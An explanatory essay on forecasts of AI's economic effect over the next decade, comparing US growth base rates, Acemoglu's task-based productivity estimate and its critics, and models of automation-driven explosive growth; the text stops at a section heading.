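# Will AI change the next ten years much? The arguments for modest change, and how to judge forecasts of a decade

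## What the question asks, and how much an ordinary decade changes

Economists measure a country's growth mainly by its real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. US real GDP grows by roughly 2 percent a year. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have published many estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the coming decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that these estimates range from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points.

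The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. The high estimate comes from a mathematical model by the research group Epoch AI, but *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of such estimates, quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally predict 30 percent growth over the next ten years. Still, serious people defend very different positions, and someone who says that AI will leave the next decade "much as usual" needs to explain what a usual decade is.

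### Three meanings of "status quo"

A person who expects the status quo may mean that people in 2036 will do the same jobs, earn about the same and live about as they do now. They may mean that recent trends will continue, so that whatever has been growing at 2 percent a year keeps growing at 2 percent. Or they may mean only that the result will fall within the range of past decades, some of which were much faster or slower than the recent trend. In most of the debate about AI, a status quo forecast means that the main measures of economy and society will stay on their recent trend, within the range of past decades. Few economists forecast no change at all, though readers often interpret their forecasts that way.

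The difference matters because someone can be right that a trend will continue and still be badly wrong to expect life to stay much the same. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a steady growth rate to US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The prediction misses by only about 5 percent, even though the period includes the Great Depression and a world war. But 58 years of growth at the pre-1929 rate of about 1.76 percent a year multiply income per person by 2.75, and over the same period farming went from one of the country's main occupations to a very small one.

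### Growth since 1950

The case for trusting the trend rests on its long record. Jones (2015) calculated in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that US GDP per person had grown by about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 in constant dollars. GDP per person fell by almost 20 percent in four years during the Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its old peak.

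Growth in single decades is less regular than that. The growth rates from 1960 onward in the table below are calculated from the yearly values in the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. The 1950s figure comes from a 2011 Mother Jones blog post, a weak source, but it roughly fits the 2.5 percent a year that Jones gives for 1950 to 1973 if the faster years after 1960 are excluded.

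| Period | Growth of US real GDP per person, per year | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.7% | 18% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.9% | 33% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.1% | 23% |
| 1980–1990 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 2000–2010 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 2010–2020 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 2014–2024 | 1.8% | 20% |

The 2010s look worse than they were because 2020 was a pandemic year; up to 2019 the rate was 1.6 percent. Across all ten-year periods in the series, not just calendar decades, growth was fastest from 1963 to 1973, at 3.2 percent a year, and slowest from 2006 to 2016, at 0.7 percent. So an ordinary decade has left the average American between 7 and 36 percent richer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*, as updated at the end of October 2026, shows output per person up 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter, well within the range of those annual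 rates.

The decade after 2006 shows how forecasts based on past growth can fail. Income per person had grown by 2.3 percent a year over the previous ten years, and at that rate it would have risen another 25 percent by 2016. A financial crisis held the actual rise to 7 percent. That was lower than in any earlier ten-year window since 1960, so even a cautious forecast that growth would stay within the range of past decades would have been wrong.

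### Productivity and the size of the workforce

GDP per person can rise because more people work or because each hour of work produces more. AI most directly affects output per hour, which is called labour productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists usually use it to measure technical progress because it excludes growth that comes from adding workers or machines. In 2025, US private businesses outside farming produced 2.6 percent more with 1.7 percent more labour and capital. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts TFP growth at 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded).

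The next table combines Jones's periods, which run up to 2007, with official figures for the years since. The recent labour productivity rates come from the Department of Labor (2026).

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | about 2.1% |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6% | about 0.5% |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6% | about 0.5% |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | about 1.5% |
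| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | about 1.5% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Jones expresses TFP in "labour-augmenting" units, which count the extra capital that technical progress brings about as part of that progress. His figures, such as 3.2 percent for 1948 to 1973, are therefore about one and a half times the official ones. Multiplying his figures by two-thirds, roughly labour's share of national income, makes the two comparable. The rows in the table also cover slightly different sectors, so small gaps between them mean little.

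Growth in output per hour halved after 1973. Jones attributes the whole slowdown to TFP, and economists still dispute why TFP growth slowed. Growth in output per hour then almost doubled in the late 1990s, when businesses were investing heavily in computers and the internet. If information technology gets all the credit, which is generous, it added about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth at its peak. Even an estimate that AI will add one point a year therefore implies that it will do nearly as much as computers did in their best years.

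Productivity growth had picked up again by 2026. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the trend at 2.5 percent, against less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2019. If that rate lasted, productivity would grow faster over the coming decade than in the 2010s and about as fast as in the good years from 1997 to 2005, but more slowly than in the two decades after the Second World War.

The workforce changes more slowly, but it has a large effect on total GDP growth. In an older table, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, estimated that the potential labour force grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1981 and by 1.1 percent a year from 1991 to 2008. Women entered paid work in large numbers in the middle of the twentieth century, while men's participation declined. CBO (2026) puts labour-force participation, the share of adults who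 work or look for work, at 62.5 percent in 2025 and projects a slow decline to 61.9 percent. As participation falls and the population ages, total GDP can grow more slowly than it did in the 1980s even if output per worker rises just as fast, so growth per person or per hour is a better guide to the effect of technology.

### How fast jobs have changed

Averages can stay steady while the work behind them changes a great deal. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measure that change since 1880 using US census records and later surveys. They sort all jobs into about 20 groups and add up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting both rises and falls as positive numbers. They call the total "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment, which added 1.7 points to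 churn, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which added 1.4.

Deming and colleagues found that churn fell for most of the record. The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railways. The last two decades of the nineteenth century were also more disruptive than any decade of the computer era, although the 1890 census data are missing, so this compares twenty years with ten. The calmest stretch in nearly 150 years was 1990 to 2017, when personal computers and the internet spread.

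Over longer periods the changes are very large. More than 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1880, and about 3 percent did in 1970. Blue-collar work's share stayed around 40 percent until 1960 and then halved by 2010, while the share in professional jobs rose from under 10 percent in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. But farming's share fell by an average of only about 4 percentage points per decade, which may well have looked gradual to people at the time. A decade can therefore seem ordinary even when it is part of a much larger change.

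Occupational churn rose sharply near the end of the record. *False Alarmism* (2017), a study reaching back to 1850 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described churn as at a historic low. Deming and colleagues agree about the years up to 2019, but when they extended the last period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, while the economy gained 19 million. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.

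It is hard to say how much of that is due to technology, because the pandemic falls in the middle of it. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last, and they considered it too early to see any direct effect of ChatGPT. A forecaster who expected in 2017 that the calm would continue was wrong about the trend within five years, even though churn stayed within its historical range.

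### The arithmetic of growth rates

Growth rates are deceptive because they compound. If income grows at a steady rate g and multiplies by M in n years, then (1 + g)ⁿ = M, so g = M^(1/n) − 1. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting that answer to an annual growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a bold prediction, but it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today.

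Delay raises the growth rate required later. If the doubling is still to happen within 15 years, but growth stays at 2 percent for the first five while firms work out what to do with the technology, growth must average 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten. Moll and Imas make this point about gradual take-up in general terms, and it applies to every forecast that combines a slow start with a very large gain by the end.

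At the low end of the published range, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would leave the economy about 1 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. At the high end, an extra 30 points a year, on top of 2 percent growth, would leave it sixteen times its present size.

It is easy to confuse totals with yearly rates. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with a scenario from the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows 18 percent a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for the decade, or about 0.07 percent a year, so the gap is about 250-fold. Even that comparison is rough, because Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Korinek's is for output.

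CBO expects potential GDP, meaning what the economy can produce without straining its capacity, to grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and by 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036. This trend forecast includes AI. CBO's budget and economic outlook mentions faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI, and the think tank AEI reports that CBO allows 0.1 percentage points a year for AI. Slow growth of the labour supply offsets the gain, so a forecast of steady growth can still include some effect from AI.

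The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts real GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over the 11 years of the federal budget window. This is well above trend, though potential output grew faster between 1950 and 2008, by an average of 3.4 percent a year. The labour force was growing by 1.6 percent a year in that period, whereas hours worked in business have grown by only 0.4 percent a year since late 2019. If that continues, 3.0 percent GDP growth requires output per hour to rise by around 2.6 percent a year, which is faster than the post-war average of 2.2 percent but slower than in 1948 to 1973. The forecast is therefore too high to be a continuation of the trend, but it is just within the range of past decades.

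Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years, but they treat 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline and call it "massive", which is fair. If the growth is per person, it would beat the best ten-year window since 1960 by a wide margin. It would still be far below what economists call explosive growth, which is about ten times faster than today's and often set at 15 to 30 percent a year or more. A decade of 4.7 percent growth per person would leave people 58 percent richer. Much of the public argument overlooks such outcomes because it treats explosive growth and the status quo as the only two options.

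### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures production, mostly at market prices, but some of what people gain from a technology has no price, as with free online services. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered Facebook users money to stay off the site for a month, and enforced the choices of a few users picked at random. In 2016 the median user wanted about $48. That is about $580 a year, or about one percent of US GDP per person, for a service that is free to users and that GDP reflects mainly through advertising sales.

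GDP also misses changes in how people spend their time. If someone uses an AI system to finish a tax return in one hour instead of four, the national accounts don't record the three hours saved. If that person used to pay an accountant, measured output may even fall. GDP excludes unpaid care, housework and the quality of leisure, as well as harms such as a worse evening spent on a more absorbing app.

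Forecasts of AI's effect mostly ignore the benefit that consumers get beyond what they pay. Cunningham's table has a column for this benefit, and the entry is "not discussed" for 13 of the 14 estimates. One of them, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, explicitly excludes new and improved products.

Counting the benefits that growth statistics omit only partly rescues the forecasts of very large change. Suppose AI brought ten free services over the decade, each worth as much to everyone as Facebook was to its median user. The unrecorded gain would be about 10 percent of income, or one percentage point a year. That is large compared with a forecast of modest change but small compared with a forecast of 30 percent growth. Past decades also had unrecorded gains, from antibiotics to web search, so it is fair to compare measured growth in an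 AI decade with that in earlier ones unless the statistics miss an unusually large share of AI's benefits. They might, since so much of AI's use is free or takes place at home. But anyone who relies on this argument should say which benefits they mean and how large they expect them to be, because otherwise no result could count against the forecast.

### Base rates and the skill of forecasters

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The World Bank series from 1960 to 2024 contains 55 ten-year windows. US income per person grew by more than 3 percent a year in two of them and by 4 percent in none. But the windows overlap, and 64 years contain only six separate decades, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 55 separate cases. A base rate of zero in six cases is a reason to think growth that fast is unlikely, but it doesn't rule it out.

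A forecast depends heavily on its reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares the new one. Recent American decades suggest steady growth, but growth has accelerated over the longer run. By the estimates that Jones reproduces, income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by about 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, by 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and by 1.94 percent over the following century. A forecaster in 1820 who took the previous three centuries as the reference class would have missed this acceleration. Another possible class is the East Asian economies that grew at double-digit rates at their peak in the twentieth century, but they were adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, which the United States cannot do on the same scale. None of these classes is obviously the right one for AI, and people who disagree about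 the next decade have often chosen different ones without saying so.

Probability forecasts can be judged by their calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about a fifth of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and these accumulate very slowly when each forecast covers ten years. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a short period. That record is good evidence of careful judgement, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee what a new technology will do to an economy in ten years.

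## From savings on tasks to national productivity

The best-known forecast of modest change comes from Acemoglu (2025). *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much of the economy's work AI will affect within ten years and multiplies that by the estimated cost savings on that work. The result is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of at most 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much, so a good part of the disagreement can be traced to particular inputs.

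### How the formula works

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting that carries the name of the economist Charles Hulten. When some activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the activity's share of the economy multiplied by the saving:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of the economy and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so productivity is 0.2 percent higher. The result is the same whether the bookkeepers work for hospitals or car makers, because what firms pay for bookkeeping already reflects how much it contributes.

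Large savings on single tasks can add little to national productivity. A tool that halves the cost of work worth 1 percent of GDP gives productivity a one-time boost of half a percent. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, stress that the extra growth stops once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

### Acemoglu's inputs

To find the share of tasks affected, Acemoglu starts with the tasks that AI could help with, which researchers call "exposed". His figure comes from work by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, who counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could significantly reduce the time it takes. Such tasks account for 19.9 percent of GDP. But a firm may still lose money by using AI for an exposed task, since it has to pay for the system and fit it into the rest of its work, so Acemoglu borrows a result about computer vision, software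 that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues calculated in 2024 that, at the costs of the time, US firms would gain from adopting computer vision in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could do the job. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent leaves about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks.

The saving on each task is the average from two studies. Noy and Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks and found a gain of about 40 percent, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14 percent among customer-service staff who received an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. This is a saving on labour, and labour makes up only 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed work, with the rest going to equipment, buildings and other capital. The total saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent, and the forecast follows:

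0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

The 0.71 percent figure in the 2024 version of the paper came from setting labour's share at 57 percent. GDP would rise by more than TFP, because firms invest more when new equipment is more profitable. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh puts the GDP gain over the decade at about 1.1 percent, or 1.8 percent at most.

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent may be too high. The early studies dealt with what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where actions lead directly to results and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is a hard-to-learn task, because the right answer depends on a lot of context and there may be no clear measure of success for a model to learn from. He expects smaller savings on such work, which lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53 percent.

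That is a cut of about a fifth. A cut of this size would result if, for example, a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on it as on easy work. The adjustment changes the forecast by little more than 0.01 percentage points a year, far less than the other inputs can, though it has received a lot of attention.

### Why the same formula can give ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel reviewed the same research a few months after Acemoglu's paper first appeared and chose higher values for three of the four inputs. They estimate a TFP gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from Acemoglu's university, lists both sets of inputs side by side. The last column below is a new calculation that starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time.

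| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Part of these that is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the biggest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's case is weakest there. Their 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks people do. That is a much looser test, because almost every office job requires reading, for instance, whether or not AI would save any time in it. The figure is also not a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. Gmyrek and colleagues went task by task and put exposure in rich countries at 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure.

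Their objection about profitability is stronger. Acemoglu applies a figure based on costs at one moment to a whole decade, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated that if costs kept falling at the recent pace of about 22 percent a year, firms would profit from using AI in around half of the exposed tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. All of these figures are for computer vision, so they are only a rough guide to language models.

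The savings estimates differ because they use different studies and figures. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant were 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was so narrow. For the customer-service staff, Aghion and Bunel use a gain of about 25 percent, the level reached after a few months, while Acemoglu uses 14 percent.

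Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs gives 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, which is 2.3 percent over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. On the evidence available in 2024, this seems more defensible than either Acemoglu's estimate or Aghion and Bunel's. It is still very uncertain, because errors in the inputs multiply. Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest values they consider plausible, and then the highest.

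They also estimate AI's effect from the record of earlier technologies, which requires no data on tasks. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932, when factories were electrifying. In the United States it grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. This is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but it assumes that AI will match two of the most productive technologies of the last century, which is the point in dispute.

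US TFP grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Adding the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel forecast would bring growth to about 1.3 percent, roughly double that rate but still a little below the rate of the computer boom.

### Estimates built up from industries

AI can do more for a bank than for a building firm, so economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have applied the task-based approach industry by industry instead of using a single average for the whole economy. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief combine measured savings on tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and likely rate of adoption, then total the results using a model of how industries buy from one another. They estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity figures are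 about 50% higher because they also include the gain from extra equipment.

The same approach gives different estimates for different countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which have large finance and technology sectors, and at 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. The low end of each range assumes slow adoption and the high end fast adoption, so the speed of adoption alone can triple the forecast for the United States.

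Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, extend the work to 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in industries that depend on manual work. Such uneven gains can slow overall productivity growth, because the industries that improve least take up a growing share of spending.

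Alex Arnon's estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model is much closer to Acemoglu's. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), Arnon forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, with a peak effect of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Apollo is an investment firm, and its table gives Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.2 to 0.4 points, which does not match their paper, so its other figures may also be unreliable. After 2035 the forecast gain averages less than 0.1 points a year, which fits the theory for a one-off improvement that is mostly complete.

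### What newer figures change

The task studies behind these estimates tested AI tools from 2022 and 2023, roughly up to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Participants mostly asked a chatbot for a draft or accepted suggestions for the next lines of code. The studies did not test AI agents, which carry out jobs of many steps on their own.

*AI Economics* (2026) describes a newer calculation that applies Hulten's theorem to records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The tasks it covers account for 18 to 20 percent of wages, about the same share as in Acemoglu's paper. But these tasks go 9 to 12 times faster, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the older evidence. The resulting estimates range from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

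Faster work explains only part of that increase. A task done ten times faster takes 90 percent less labour. If 90 percent replaces 27 percent in Acemoglu's formula and everything else stays the same, the ten-year gain rises from 0.66 to 2.2 percent, or 0.22 points a year. That is more than three times his estimate but well short of 1.8 points. Reaching 1.8 points also requires assuming that people use AI for all exposed tasks, not just the 23 percent where Acemoglu assumes it is profitable. A 90 percent saving on tasks that account for 20 percent of wages gives 18 percent over ten years. This is a gain in labour productivity, which is larger than the gain in TFP. The assumption about adoption therefore raises the estimate at least as much as the new evidence on speed does.

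Usage records also cover only people who chose to bring a task to an AI system, presumably because they expected it to help. They contain little information about work for which nobody tried AI or people gave up on it. They omit any time a person spends checking and correcting the answer after the conversation ends, and they don't show whether an employer got more output from the hours saved. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. A randomised workplace experiment covers fewer tasks and soon goes out of date, but it measures more of what usage records omit.

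*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead sets out three scenarios up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, although anyone can change the inputs. The MIT Stone Center lists the inputs in a form close to Acemoglu's. Labour's share is 60 percent in all three scenarios.

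| Scenario | Tasks affected | Part where AI is in use | Fall in cost (log units) | TFP gain over six years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.12 points |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.1% | 0.51 points |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 13.4% | 2.10 points |

Log units let economists add up large changes. A fall of 0.30 makes the work about 26 percent cheaper, and a fall of 0.80 makes it about 55 percent cheaper. The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's total in six years instead of ten. If the rest of the economy kept up its pace of 2007 to 2019, the extreme scenario would bring TFP growth to about 2.7 percent a year, faster than in the decades after the Second World War. None of the inputs in the extreme scenario is absurd on its own, but they are assumptions that span a range of possibilities, and nobody has measured AI in use across anything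 like 30 percent of the economy's work.

The formula can also be used to work out what a given growth forecast requires. For AI to add one point a year to TFP growth, the share of tasks affected multiplied by the cost saving on those tasks must be about 10 percent over the decade. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, AI would have to affect 69 percent of all tasks, which is hard to imagine by the mid-2030s. If AI removed 90 percent of the labour from the tasks it affected, the saving would be 48 percent of their cost, and it would need to affect only 21 percent of tasks. Anyone who expects a gain of one point a year should be able to say what share of tasks and what saving they are assuming.

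### Where the formula becomes unreliable

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. It treats each task's share of the economy as fixed, but a large fall in cost will change how much of the task people buy. With Acemoglu's numbers, this makes little difference. The exact gain is 0.67 percent if people keep buying everything in the same proportions, and 0.72 percent if they buy enough more of the cheaper work to keep its share of spending constant.

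When savings are large, the effect on output depends heavily on how people change their spending. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a fifth of the economy's work by 90 percent. The simple formula gives a gain of 18 percent. If people keep buying everything in the same proportions, output rises by 22 percent, and if spending shares stay constant, it rises by 58 percent. The formula gives the same answer in both cases. In models that distinguish between them, the work that AI has not improved plays a central role. A calculation in Acemoglu's style is therefore unsuitable for the very large changes that some forecasters expect, whatever inputs it uses.

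Acemoglu's estimate also counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, objects that the estimate covers only some of the four channels through which AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's own theory. The most obvious gap is new goods and services. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but he focuses much of his discussion on harmful ones, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, which can raise GDP while leaving people worse off.

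Faster research is probably the more important omission. Cheaper bookkeeping raises productivity once, whereas a better way of finding new ideas could permanently raise its growth rate. Aghion and Bunel also leave this effect out of their estimate, so they suggest that readers may treat it as a lower bound. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. They also note that people still have to test millions of candidate materials in a laboratory, and they do not predict when the benefits would arrive.

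Their estimate could also be too high. Aghion and Bunel argue that dominant companies discouraged new firms and held back growth after the computer boom. With AI, a few large companies control much of the necessary data and computing power from the start.

One approach that does allow for research treats AI as part of the software industry and estimates how much growth past investment in software has produced. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, the announcement of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, puts the result at up to 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. These figures are close to the OECD's, which is reassuring because the methods differ. But this method extrapolates from recent investment trends, so it could not capture a sharp break with them.

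### Acemoglu's view in 2026

Acemoglu has largely kept to his estimate. In June 2026 he told Fortune that he expected AI to profitably automate around 5 percent of tasks and add about 0.55 percent to TFP over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Two months earlier he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). The official data are so far consistent with his estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff judge the effect on national productivity to be small up to now (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

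Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" in an October exchange reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu, 2026), his slides for a talk at the World Bank in May, begins with AI's "tremendous potential" and cites the same studies of programmers, writers and customer-service staff. But he thinks companies are developing AI in the wrong direction. As Walsh explains, he sees larger gains in tools that would give electricians, nurses or teachers reliable information when they need it, and he would change his forecast substantially if AI affected many more tasks within the decade or made discoveries such as new drugs and materials.

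Criticism of Acemoglu's estimate grew in August 2026, when The Economist published a long attack on his work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reports that the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers criticised the 2024 calculation. It also reports that Acemoglu objected strongly to The Economist's article but conceded that he had missed "agentic AI". Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, took Acemoglu's side, though she shares some of the magazine's doubts about the data in his earlier work on institutions.

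The concession matters because agents affect the most important inputs. They can do work that a chatbot could not, which raises the share of tasks exposed to AI. They also need less human time per task, which raises both the saving and the fraction of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable. If agents doubled both the exposed share and the profitable fraction, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 2.7 percent over ten years, or 0.27 points a year. That is four times his forecast, but most people would still call it modest.

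In the Fortune interview he said that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). Lichtenberg reports that he doubts it is near. He may well be right that explosive growth would require AI that capable. But his own formula gives a TFP gain of about one percentage point a year if AI removes 90 percent of the labour from the fifth of tasks he already counts as exposed, and if firms find it worth using in all of them. That gain would depend more on cost, reliability and adoption than on AI that can do everything.

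## How automation could speed up growth, and what could hold it back

Acemoglu's formula treats AI as a set of savings on existing work, each of which raises output once. People who expect explosive growth think AI could remove the main limit on growth today, which is the supply of workers. A rich country can build more machines quickly, but it can't quickly add workers, and most machines produce little without people to work with them.

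### The case for a break with the trend

Suppose a delivery firm doubles its vans but keeps the same drivers. It will deliver hardly any more parcels. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it explains why investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. If the vans could load, drive and repair themselves, twice as many vans would deliver twice as many parcels, and the firm could spend the extra income on more vans. An economy in which machines did all the work could grow as fast as it built machines:

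growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

With roughly typical US values (20 percent of output invested, 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, 5 percent depreciation), this gives growth of only 3 percent a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and are also cheap for what they produce. Growth of 20 percent a year would take $1.25 of output per dollar of capital, about three times as much as now. AI might achieve that, since a $30,000 computer doing work for which a person earns $60,000 a year would pay for itself in six months. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the effective workforce would grow at double-digit rates if computing cost no more than it does today and an AI worker needed about as much of it as a human brain. How much computing such a worker would need is very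 uncertain.

Growth also depends on how much people invest. At 40 cents of output per dollar of capital, an economy that invested half its output would grow by 15 percent a year. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), a short press report, describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth is at one rate or the other depending on how saving responds.

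Research could speed up growth in a second way, because a new battery design, unlike a machine, can be used in every factory at once. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu argues that doubling the number of workers and machines would more than double output. They would produce twice as much with existing ideas, and the larger economy could also fund more research. Besiroglu thinks that for much of history more people produced more ideas, which supported still more people, and that growth levelled off because human populations can't grow by more than a few percent a year. The number of AI researchers wouldn't be limited in this way.

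Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that standard growth models predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. With realistic parameter values, the result holds even without the extra boost from new ideas and if investment takes time. Sceptics accept the theory. Moll and Imas, for example, note that an undergraduate textbook model produces explosive growth if machines can replace labour, and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent.

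In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how likely it is that AI able to do most or all of what people do would lead to explosive growth lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent. These are conditional forecasts, which means they apply only if such AI arrives. They don't cover when that will happen, but in 2023 Besiroglu expected the main wave of automation around the middle of the century.

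### Why a few slow tasks matter so much

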